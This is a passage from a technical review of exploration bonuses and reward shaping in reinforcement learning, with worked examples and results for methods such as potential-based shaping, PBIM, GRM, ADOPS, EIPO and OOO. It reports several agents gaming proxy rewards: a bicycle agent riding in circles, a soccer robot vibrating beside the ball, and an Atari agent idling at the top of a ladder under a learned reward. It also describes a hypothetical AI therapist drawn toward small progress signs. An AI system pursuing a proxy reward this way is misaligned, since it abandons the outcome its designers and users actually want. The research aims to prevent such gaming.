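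Chen and colleagues present the result as a case of a biased objective, but they also describe a possibility that seems more likely, that the agents stayed with the easy bonuses in the corridor and never discovered the goal. The goal gives a reward at every step, so an agent can keep collecting it, just as it can keep collecting bonuses in the corridor. At a discount factor of 0.99, a goal ten steps away would be worth about 90, and the corridor could compete only if its weighted bonus were about 0.9 per step. If the bonus was smaller than that, the combined objective already favored the goal, and the agents' mistake was failing to discover it. EIPO, Chen and colleagues' method for adjusting the balance between the bonus and the true reward, did best. It gave the bonus more influence for the first half million steps and shifted toward the true reward after about a million, once the agent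 had found the goal. Agents with no bonus did slightly worse than EIPO, possibly because some of them never reached the goal either.

Malegaonkar and colleagues report a more extreme case of exploration stopping too early. In one version of MysteryPath, they subtracted 1/128 from the agent's reward for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy is unchanged. But without an exploration bonus, no agent reached the goal in 20 million steps. The agents learned to avoid the penalty by moving at random among squares they already knew to be safe.

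E3B and NovelD, two bonuses for observations that are new within the episode, solved the problem. In the runs with a recorded first success, that success came within 10,000 steps. NovelD's bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty, so it cannot have worked by exceeding the penalty. A small bonus can be enough to get an agent to the goal, which is useful because the true reward can overtake a small bonus more easily.

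The true reward can also take over too soon. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The final room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut and forgoing the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the RND bonus gave agents too little incentive to save their keys, and that agents only rarely saved them by accident.

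### Old bonuses in the value estimates

Suppose a Q-learning agent has correctly learned that a loop is worth 10, and the designer then switches off the bonus. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward its new target. If the target were simply zero, the estimate would fall below the goal's 0.904 after 23 visits. But the target is the reward plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state, and in a loop the next state has the same outdated value. Each visit therefore removes only a thousandth of the estimate:

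Q ← Q + 0.1(0 + 0.99Q − Q) = 0.999Q

The agent needs about 2,400 more visits before it prefers the goal, all of them without any bonus.

Morere and Ramos tested what happens without that extra experience. In a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, they removed the bonus and stopped the agents' learning after 30 episodes. Returns dropped sharply for agents whose Q estimates included the bonus, while agents that had learned separate estimates for the two rewards continued to do well.

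In a second test, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drop them off for a reward of 1, with a penalty of 0.1 for each attempt in the wrong place. Morere and Ramos stopped exploration once an agent had passed five test episodes in a row. Agents with combined estimates then averaged −33, the equivalent of over 300 wrong attempts, compared with 0.08 for agents with separate ones. These results show that a bonus can still affect the estimates after it is removed, but not how long those effects last, since Morere and Ramos had also stopped the agents from learning in the cliff test.

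### After the last reachable reward

Once an agent has collected every true reward it can reach, the threshold is zero, so a bonus of any size outweighs the true reward. Burda and colleagues judged that the RND agents had reached this point, based on the agents' estimates of future true reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents jumped over the skull, moved between the laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall!, another Atari game. Burda and colleagues call the behaviour frequent but do not report how often it happened.

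The return calculation may have encouraged the risk-taking because death did not cut off future bonuses. The agents also had no more true reward to lose. Lowering the bonus's weight would not have removed the incentive, although it could have slowed how quickly the agents learned from it. Ending the episode after the agent collects the last reachable true reward would remove the incentive, but only if the bonus return also ended there.

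### A task in which the weight makes no difference

Malegaonkar and colleagues also prove that in one kind of task, the mixed objective has the same best policies as the true reward, whatever the weight on the bonus. The agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule, then must repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode, and the screen looks the same throughout the recall stage. The result holds for any bonus that is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far.

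This holds because the agent's choices affect only how long the episode lasts. An episode with seven correct symbols includes every observation from an episode with three, in the same order, followed by more. It therefore earns more true reward and at least as much bonus, so the agent doesn't have to trade one for the other. If the true reward is given all at once at the end, the discount factor also has to be above 0.9. Otherwise the tenth correct symbol, which raises the true reward from 0.9 to 1, would not be worth the extra step.

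The argument would fail if each step carried a penalty, because an early mistake would then reduce the agent's total penalty. It would also fail if the agent could choose what to observe, because it could then give up true reward for more interesting observations.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Across six kinds of network, adding E3B or NovelD changed the success rate by no more than 0.08. NovelD gave almost no bonus in this task, so the E3B test is more informative. The proof covers only the best policy, and three of the networks almost never recalled the full sequence, with or without a bonus.

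## Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles. The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the other half, so it could keep collecting reward forever without reaching the goal.

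A small enough weight would make the circles worth less than the goal. The alternative is to change what the reward pays for.

### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures like this one to the form of the shaping reward. Another of their cases was a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Their remedy gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in that score at each step:

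F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, the score could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding toward the goal would then earn reward and riding away would cost about as much. Over a path of N steps, the discounted payments add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the task never ends and the scores are bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

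If state A has a score of 1, state B has a score of 2, and the discount factor is 0.99, moving from A to B earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. Moving back earns 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01, or about −1.00 after one step of discounting. The round trip therefore earns about −0.02, whatever B's score is. A plain bonus of 1 for moving from A to B would earn 1 on every round trip, or about 50 in total after discounting if the agent looped forever.

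The −0.02 is not a penalty for looping. Going round forever costs 1 in total, but so does every other endless path that starts at A. The same cancellation applies from any state onward, so shaping changes the value of each action by the same amount:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from every action's value doesn't change the actions' ranking, so the best action remains the best even if the designer's scores are nonsense.

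Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that is not a discounted change in a score produces a worse policy in some tasks. A designer who knows more about the task can sometimes use other rewards safely. In the symbol-recall task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, for example, any non-negative bonus left the best policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

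Leaving the best policy unchanged does not guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind learned only marginally faster. It was, however, much less sensitive to changes in the scale of the rewards, which is useful in practice because the weight is hard to choose. This fits the theory, since the sum still cancels if every score is multiplied by ten.

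### Discounting and the end of the episode

The cancellation works only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the agent. If the shaping reward is the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the agent discounts at 0.99, the agent gains 1 by moving from A to B and loses 0.99 by moving back, for a net gain of 0.01 per round.

A larger problem arises when episodes can end in different states. Ng and colleagues proved their result for tasks that run forever or always end in the same state. Many training environments stop after a fixed number of steps or have several exits, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent finishes. Suppose a goal and a pit are each ten steps away, with γ = 0.99. The goal has a true reward of 1 and a score Φ of 0, while the pit has no true reward but a mistaken score of 5. Ending in the pit is then worth 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.5, to the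 agent, while reaching the goal is worth about 0.9.

The standard fix, which Marek Grześ gave in 2017, is to set the score to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent ends in. The final added reward is then −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent is leaving, so the agent no longer gets the 5 for stepping into the pit.

### Novelty bonuses that the agent pays back

A potential in its original form depends on the state alone. A novelty bonus also depends on history, since the same room earns less on the tenth visit than on the first. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert such bonuses. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), lets the agent collect its bonuses as usual and takes them all back at the last step. If F_t is the bonus at step t and the last step is N − 1, the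 agent receives

F′_t = F_t at every step before the last

F′_(N−1) = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

The divisions compensate for discounting. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of three steps and a deduction on the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three bonuses are worth 2.97 in total, so the deduction has to be 3.06, which discounting reduces to 2.97.

At any point in an episode, the deduction will cancel every bonus the agent has yet to collect. The rest of the deduction is for bonuses already collected, and no later action can change it. The best policy for the mixed objective is therefore also the best for the true reward. The proof requires that a bonus depend only on what the agent has done so far. RND meets this condition, but empowerment generally does not, because it depends partly on the agent's future actions.

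Forbes and colleagues point out that an agent has difficulty learning from a correction at the very end of an episode, and they count this as an advantage. At first the agent has not connected the bonuses with the final deduction, so it pursues them and still reaches new places. But if every step gives a small bonus and the last one brings a large deduction, the agent may also learn to undervalue places it reaches late in an episode, which in an exploration task are often the places it should visit. The normalised version from Forbes and colleagues subtracts the running average bonus from each bonus, so that neither the early steps nor the last one is biased on average.

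Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the idea by letting the designer choose when the agent pays each bonus back. In generalized reward matching (GRM), the payment at step t is

F′_t = F_t − Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ m(t, i)

where i runs from 0 to t and m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the agent returns at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and none may fall due before the agent has received the bonus. In the simplest version the agent returns every bonus after a delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. A delay of zero cancels the bonus at once, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. The paper also proves that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

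They tested both methods in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a square in the same episode, with separate counts for squares visited with and without the key. At α = 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.995, an agent that has just stepped onto a new square beside the goal can earn 0.0125 by waiting there for one step, while the delay costs it only 0.005. The plain bonus therefore rewards dawdling. PPO agents trained for 10 million steps gave these results in that setting:

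| Added reward | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | did not converge | 635 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The gap between 62 steps and about 37 is large and in the direction the theory predicts. The smaller differences are less reliable, because each row appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment. Unnormalised GRM with a delay of 1 gave the shortest episodes here, but it never learned the task when α was changed slightly, to 0.02. A delay of 10 gave the most consistent results across the settings.

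In an easier setting, with a smaller bonus and a discount factor of 0.99, normalised PBIM took longer to converge than the plain bonus (1.67 million steps versus 1.46 million). Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent learned about the deduction before it had solved the task, and so stopped exploring too soon.

Both 2024 papers also used a grid in which the agent walks along a cliff edge to a goal. Agents can solve the short version without a bonus, so it tests whether an unnecessary bonus does harm. In the first paper, agents with plain RND did not reach the goal, while those with normalised PBIM did as well as agents without a bonus. A longer cliff was meant to show that PBIM also helps when rewards are sparse. The first paper reported a significant gain over no bonus there, but in the second, agents without a bonus were among the best. The evidence that PBIM helps learning therefore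 comes mainly from DoorKey.

### Correcting a bonus only where it misleads

Neither method carried over to Montezuma's Revenge. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined each with RND and found that PBIM agents never scored a point. An episode could last 4,500 steps, and PBIM's deduction at the end divides the earliest bonuses by 0.99 raised to roughly that power, so the final reward can reach the order of −10¹⁹. After receiving penalties that large, the agents ended up standing still. GRM with a delay of 1 avoided such penalties but scored significantly below plain RND. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which fades the bonus out during training, also scored below plain RND, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

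PBIM and GRM cancel the whole bonus, including the parts that do no harm. The 2025 paper's own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only if it would reverse the verdict of the true reward. It relies on separate estimates for the two rewards. Let Q_E be the true return the agent expects after an action and V_E the true return it expects from the state on average, both under its current policy. Let V_I be the bonus return it expects from the state, and V_I(s′) the same for the next state. ADOPS first calculates how much worse the action looks than the average once the bonus F counts too:

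gap = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′))

It then adds a correction F₂ to the bonus:

F₂ = min(0, gap − ε) if Q_E < V_E

F₂ = max(0, gap) if Q_E ≥ V_E

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose an action is 0.3 worse than average on the true reward but 0.5 better on the bonus. The gap is −0.2, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by just over 0.2 and the action again looks slightly worse than average. If the action were only 0.1 better on the bonus, the gap would be positive and the bonus would stay as it was. An action that is good for the task but poor in novelty gets a top-up instead.

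With exact values, ADOPS preserves the set of best policies. The proof holds even if episodes never end or bonuses depend on the future. It does assume that training settles only on stable policies, meaning roughly that the agent would not prefer any policy that differs by one action in one state. In practice, the agent has to estimate the values, and its estimates are poor early in training. The formula also implies that ADOPS never cuts a bonus while the agent's true-reward estimates are all zero, so it cannot stop a distraction that keeps the agent from finding the true reward.

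All three versions of ADOPS beat PBIM, GRM and PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, but only the one that phases the correction in gradually beat plain RND by a significant margin (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). These results from one game give ADOPS modest support. Halving the weight on the bonus sped up learning with ADOPS, but the researchers didn't report plain RND at half weight, so part of the advantage might disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

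### When training stops early

All these guarantees concern the best policy, but a training run may end with a different one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s). The shaping reward therefore acts as an initial guess about each state's value, which the agent then has to correct through experience.

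An agent can take a long time to unlearn a badly chosen score. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the loop from the previous section a score of 10 and every other state a score of 0. The best policy is still to go to the goal, but the agent behaves as if its initial estimate of the loop's value were 10. It needs about 2,400 visits to correct this, just like the agent whose bonus the designer had switched off. If training stopped after 1,000 visits, the finished agent would stay in the loop.

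Something similar may have happened in DoorKey. Agents with normalised PBIM still took 51 steps per episode after 10 million steps of training, while the best agents took about 36. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the late deduction misled the agents so much that they could not reach the best policy in reasonable time. That would be persistence in the learning process rather than in the objective. The theorem implies that enough training would remove it, provided the algorithm converges to a best policy, but gives no upper bound on the training needed.

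In a short run, the quality of the score matters as much as its form. An accurate score gives the agent a head start, which probably explains why the shaped agents' lead in Generals.io shrank. Training a second group of agents with a very different score can reveal a lingering bias. If the task has a single best policy, both groups should end up with it, so a consistent difference between them means that at least one group is still following its score.

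### State values as a score and as a reward

The best possible score for a state is its true value V*(s), the return an agent would collect from there by acting perfectly. Ng and colleagues recommended it for cases where the designer knows it or can approximate it. The total reward for a step is then

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

which on average is zero for the best action and negative for every other. An agent no longer has to look ahead, because the next reward already tells it whether the move was a mistake. This quantity is called the advantage of the action.

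A designer might think it simpler to pay the agent V*(s) itself in each state, since good states deserve good rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go, even when only a little of the value gets into the reward. They say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1,

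c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

The constants allow for rescaling, which does not affect what an agent prefers. β is the degree of conflation. When it is near 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and when it is 1, the proxy is the value function. The agent runs forever and maximises its average reward per step, so V* here is the total amount by which future rewards from a state exceed that average.

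Their example has three states. The true reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal, and a large amount M at the terminal goal. Each time the agent tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. There it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which returns it to the common state on the next step. The best policy always tries to move on and averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1.

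With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy averages 0.97. Relative to the common state, the terminal goal has a value of about 99. The instrumental goal has a value of about 97 because it is one step away from the reward of 100. With β = 0.05, c = 1 and k = 0, the proxy reward at the instrumental goal is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9. Staying there earns 3.9 on every step, while the best policy averages about 1.0 in proxy reward because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal and gets the worst possible true reward. In this example, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to cause this.

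The theorem generalises the calculation. For any fixed degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 suffice.

The same values do no harm when used as a potential, where the added reward is the change in value from one state to the next. The changes are not discounted because the agent maximises an average reward. The agent gets 97 for reaching the instrumental goal, 2 for going on to the terminal goal and −99 for returning to the common state, which adds up to zero over a full round. Staying at the instrumental goal adds nothing to its true reward of −1, so the agent has an incentive to leave.

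Using the advantage as the whole reward also preserves the best policies, but the advantage must be more accurate than a potential would need to be. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. Errors in a potential don't change the best policies, because the potential is added to the true reward and its errors cancel along with the rest of it.

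Designers can conflate reward and value by hand when they reward intermediate steps, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards learned from human choices. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The standard learning method assumes that they judge only the rewards inside the clips, so it assigns the promising position a reward of its own. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This conflates reward and value completely, and in the three-state example it produces the worst policy once M is slightly above 1 (for small ε).

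Their real example comes from agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to the key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. This resembles the three-state example because completing the level ended the game and its rewards, while the agent could keep collecting reward at the top of the ladder. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window without catching the suspect.

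The ladder is good evidence that an agent can get stuck on a means to an end, but weaker evidence for the theorem. Marklund and colleagues did not measure β in the game, and they expect their definition to be too strict for most learned rewards. They proved the result only for the three-state example. For other environments, they offer two warning signs: states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with high value but poor reward that it can visit as often as it likes. An AI therapist rewarded for each small sign of progress would face both, because it could not often reach the state where a patient is cured, since cured patients leave, but could keep returning to the state where a patient makes the same small step.

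## Reducing or separating the added reward during training

A designer who cannot put an added reward into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged can still limit its influence on the final agent. The simplest method is annealing, which lowers the weight of the added reward during training, usually to zero. The designer can also adjust the weight according to how much true reward the agent is giving up, or train one policy to explore and another to do the task.

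### Lowering the weight on a schedule

In the earlier loop example, with a constant bonus of 1 and a goal ten steps away, reaching the goal is worth more than looping once the bonus weight is below about 0.009. If the weight falls linearly from 0.1 to zero, it crosses that threshold 91% of the way through the schedule. The agent then has only the remaining 9%, plus any training after the schedule ends, to learn to prefer the goal, which is a reason to end the schedule early.

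Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did so. They trained simulated humanoids and four-legged robots to compete in pairs at games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner received 1,000 and the loser −1,000 when the game ended, but an agent that cannot yet stand or walk almost never wins. The agents therefore also received an exploration reward at every step, for things like staying upright and moving toward the goal. The combined reward was

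r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t)R_t

where s_t is the exploration reward and R_t is the result of the game, which is zero until the last step. The factor α fell linearly to zero within the first 10–15% of a typical run.

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both rewards throughout, and played them against the annealed agents in sets of 800 games. The annealed agents won by a clear margin in sumo and penalty kicks. Some of the agents trained on the sum had learned to maximise one part of the exploration reward. The sumo wrestlers stood and moved toward the centre of the ring, and the goalkeepers learned to stand but not to defend. The kickers carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it, which an annealed goalkeeper could easily stop.

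The size of the rewards helps explain the sumo result. A humanoid received 5 for each step it stayed upright. At the discount factor of 0.995, receiving this forever is worth 1,000, the same as a win. If we ignore the smaller terms, an agent that stays upright and then wins collects a discounted total of about 1,000, no matter when it wins. Standing through a 500-step draw still yields about 840, even after the penalty of −1,000 for drawing, so winning was only modestly better. The opponents may have contributed too, since a kicker gains little by improving against a goalkeeper that only stands.

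The right speed for a schedule is hard to guess. Fu, Peng and Lee (2023), in *Go Beyond Imagination*, trained agents in MiniGrid mazes with a novelty bonus whose weight shrank by a fixed fraction ρ at every step. The bonus already faded with visit counts, but only slowly, because each episode had a new layout. In a maze with 12 rooms, they compared several rates:

- At ρ = 10⁻⁶, the weight halved about every 690,000 steps. It was sometimes close to zero before the agent had found any goal, and some agents learned nothing useful.
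- At ρ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the weight halved about every 1.4 million steps. The bonus was still large late in training, and the agents learned the task more slowly.

Doubling the rate was therefore enough to take it from too slow to too fast. The rates Fu and colleagues chose for their 12 mazes differed by up to a factor of 30. They set each rate so that the bonus would be near zero by the end of training, which requires knowing roughly how long the agent needs to learn the task.

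### Tying the weight to progress

A schedule based only on time lowers the reward for easy and difficult discoveries alike. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) lowered it separately for each goal in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*. Their agent played Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, and received intrinsic rewards for reaching goals that a language model suggested. An RND network measured how familiar each goal was, so the reward for frequently suggested goals fell over time while the reward for unusual ones stayed high.

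When Liu and colleagues froze this network, the rewards stopped falling. The agents did slightly better early in training but much worse later, which the researchers attribute to agents repeating simple tasks. Doubling the overall scale of the rewards was catastrophic, while halving it reduced performance only slightly.

Another option is to tie the weight to success at the task. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, used the reward formula from Bansal and colleagues in a game where teams of two try to eliminate each other with bombs. They replaced the linear schedule with

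α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

where x is the average number of opponents eliminated per game, from 0 to 2. The exploration reward has its full weight when the agent eliminates nobody, a weight of 0.17 at one opponent per game and 0.02 at two.

This lets the weight rise again when the task gets harder. The agent first faced opponents that stood still, and after about 5 million steps it was winning often enough to face moving ones. Its eliminations then dropped and α rose, which encouraged it to explore and place bombs again. An agent with a linear schedule reached the moving opponents at about the same time but never did well enough to move past them. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning could have improved the linear schedule, and they trained only one agent of each kind for this comparison.

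Tying the weight to success can also go wrong. In Pommerman, opponents sometimes blow themselves up, so α can fall even if the agent has learned nothing. A more serious problem is that the proxy itself can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal, in which case the bonus stays at full weight indefinitely.

### When removing the bonus undoes learning

Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) keeps the designer's advice out of the agent's estimates of true reward. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent learns Q from the true reward and a separate estimate, Φ, from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest combined value

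Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

and the weight ξ falls to zero before training ends. Because the advice never enters the rewards from which Q is learned, the agent has no old bonuses to unlearn, unlike the agents with combined estimates that Morere and Ramos tested.

In the original PIES experiments, good advice sped up learning without changing the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes PIES as converging to a best policy under the method's stated conditions, even when the advice is misleading. The designers of an earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice, made a similar claim, but the researchers who developed PIES showed that the earlier method can change the best policy.

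PIES still needs a schedule. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and withdraw good advice too soon.

Forbes and colleagues applied the PIES schedule to the RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, reducing the bonus's weight linearly from 1 to zero over the first half of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and did not recover during the second half. They probably did well early on because the falling weight passed through values that suited the game better than 1.

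The agents had learned to collect true rewards while they had the bonus, so the drop suggests they still needed it to keep collecting them. Because true rewards in this game are far apart, an agent that drifts from its route after the bonus is gone may receive no reward to guide it back. By contrast, every sumo match ends with a result, so Bansal and colleagues' agents could keep learning from the true reward.

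The agents kept their gains when Forbes and colleagues left the bonus in place and phased in the ADOPS correction instead. But annealing does not always fail in Montezuma's Revenge. When Chen and colleagues lowered the RND weight linearly to a preset minimum, their agents averaged 2,217 points, about the same as the 2,280 with a constant weight. If that minimum was above zero, it would help explain why their result differs from the PIES result.

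### A limit on lost true reward

EIPO, the method by Chen and colleagues that did best in their navigation task, adjusts the weight by checking whether the bonus is costing the agent true reward. It starts from a constrained problem:

maximise J_mixed(π), subject to J_true(π) = the highest true return any policy can earn

A policy that meets this condition cannot give up true reward for novelty, but the condition is hard to enforce because nobody knows the highest possible true return in advance.

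EIPO therefore trains two policies. The task policy aims for the true reward, and its return serves as an estimate of the unknown maximum. The mixed policy aims for both rewards, and a multiplier α sets the cost of earning less true reward than the task policy:

J = J_mixed(π_mixed) + α[J_true(π_mixed) − J_true(π_task)]

For the mixed policy, this is the same as maximising the bonus plus (1 + α) times the true reward. Raising α from 0 to 9 therefore has the same effect on its choices as cutting the bonus's weight from 1 to 0.1. Training repeats a cycle:

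1. The task policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from those games to increase J. This stage ends when J stops rising.
2. EIPO compares the true returns of the two policies. It raises α if the mixed policy earns less than the task policy, and lowers α if it earns more.
3. The mixed policy plays, and the task policy learns from those games to reduce J, partly by increasing its own true return. This stage ends when J stops falling.

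EIPO lets the task policy learn from rewards that the mixed policy discovers. This works only while the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO limits how far an update can move them apart. Chen and colleagues tried switching stages after every training update, but the agents did worse, possibly because neither policy had enough time to learn.

In the navigation task, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off, as the agent found the goal, and then rose. The early fall is slightly puzzling because α should stay constant while neither policy earns any true reward. The mixed policy may already have reached the goal occasionally, or errors in the estimated returns may have lowered α.

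On the Atari games, EIPO beat RND with a linearly decaying weight with probability 0.59, compared with 0.65 against training on the true reward alone. The comparison with the decaying weight is the better test of whether the constraint adds anything, and the advantage there is modest. These are the mean scores in six of the games:

| Game | True reward only | RND | RND, true reward rescaled | Decaying RND | EIPO |
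|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Carnival | 5,019 | 5,053 | 4,513 | 4,791 | 5,534 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

Rescaling the true reward is a much simpler change that can sometimes solve the problem. In James Bond, dividing the true reward by a running estimate of its variation alone brought RND back to the level of training without a bonus. EIPO and the decaying version both include this rescaling, so the constraint accounts for only part of EIPO's gain over plain RND. In Elevator Action, rescaling helped little and the constraint produced most of the improvement.

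In most games α rose over time, as a designer would expect. In Carnival, however, the agent needed more exploration late in training. Its score under EIPO jumped near the end as α fell and the bonus gained weight, whereas a decaying schedule would have given the bonus little weight by then. EIPO is not reliable in every game. In Gopher it scored far below plain RND and slightly below training without a bonus.

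EIPO also performed less consistently when the bonus was ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next state. In Kaboom, the screen flashes when the agent dies, so ICM rewards dying, and EIPO only reduced the harm. In Enduro, EIPO with ICM did poorly because it could not turn the bonus off completely. The bonus's relative weight in the formula is 1/(1 + α), which never reaches zero.

Forbes and colleagues criticise EIPO because it needs extra networks and computing and doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same. The ideal constraint would provide most of that guarantee, but the algorithm only estimates both sides of it. Even the ideal constraint would allow novelty-seeking that doesn't reduce the true reward, such as jumping over the skull in Montezuma's Revenge after collecting every reward within reach.

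### One policy to explore and another for the task

A designer can also let one policy explore and use another, the task policy, as the final agent. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, which Schäfer and colleagues proposed in 2021. The task policy learned from the true reward alone, while a penalty kept the exploring policy close to it. The method did well in James Bond (14,996) and Star Gunner (42,300) but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. This is probably because a task policy that has never found a reward gives no useful direction, so staying close to it only limits exploration.

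Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed this tie between the policies in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*. In their method, OOO, an exploring policy learns from any existing data and then acts in the environment, with both the true reward and an RND bonus. When the interaction budget runs out, a new policy learns from the complete record with the true reward alone. Its value estimates therefore contain no old bonuses, although it can learn only from what the exploring policy recorded.

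In a small example, an agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a wall, and its demonstrations all take the longer route over the top. The agent keeps to that route without a bonus. A large visit-count bonus makes it explore widely and sometimes reach the goal from below, but the best policy for the mixed objective does not head for the goal. A new policy trained on the same recorded attempts finds the shortest path under the wall. No recorded attempt follows that path from start to finish, so the policy must have combined parts of different attempts.

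A bonus that would fade with unlimited experience often stays large throughout a training run of realistic length. Mark and colleagues measured the bonus in a task where a robot hand moves an object and in a maze for a four-legged robot. It did not approach zero in either task, and in the maze it rose during training. They had removed the existing data near the maze's goal, so the robot had to explore that area itself.

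Retraining usually improved results. Mark and colleagues applied OOO to two existing methods, IQL and Cal-QL, on six robot-hand and simulated-kitchen tasks. The average score rose from 66.7 to 84.3 with IQL and from 65.6 to 75 with Cal-QL, although Cal-QL did worse on two of the kitchen tasks. In two walking tasks with sparse rewards, the average success rate was 0% without a bonus, 27.5% with RND, and 73% with RND and retraining. In some of these runs, the new policy learned to reach the goal even though the exploring policy did not.

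Mark and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from starting again with a fresh network, which could help because networks can overfit to their early experience. They trained new policies on the same record but kept the bonus. These did substantially worse than policies trained on the true reward alone, which is good evidence that removing the bonus mattered.

The new policy also needs a pessimistic learning method, one that avoids overestimating actions the record does not cover. Earlier work on separate policies had used standard reinforcement learning, but when Mark and colleagues tried one such method, TD3, on the same data, its value estimates exploded and it learned nothing useful. A policy learning from a fixed record cannot discover such errors by trying the overrated actions, as an agent that can still act would.

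OOO needs extra computation and can be sensitive to the settings of the final training stage. For the harder tasks, Mark and colleagues also had to increase the bonus's weight and train the new policy on rewarded steps more often than they occurred in the recorded data. Retraining doesn't help if that data is too poor. In the four-legged robot's maze, Cal-QL scored 0 with or without retraining, while IQL rose from 0 to 21 with it.

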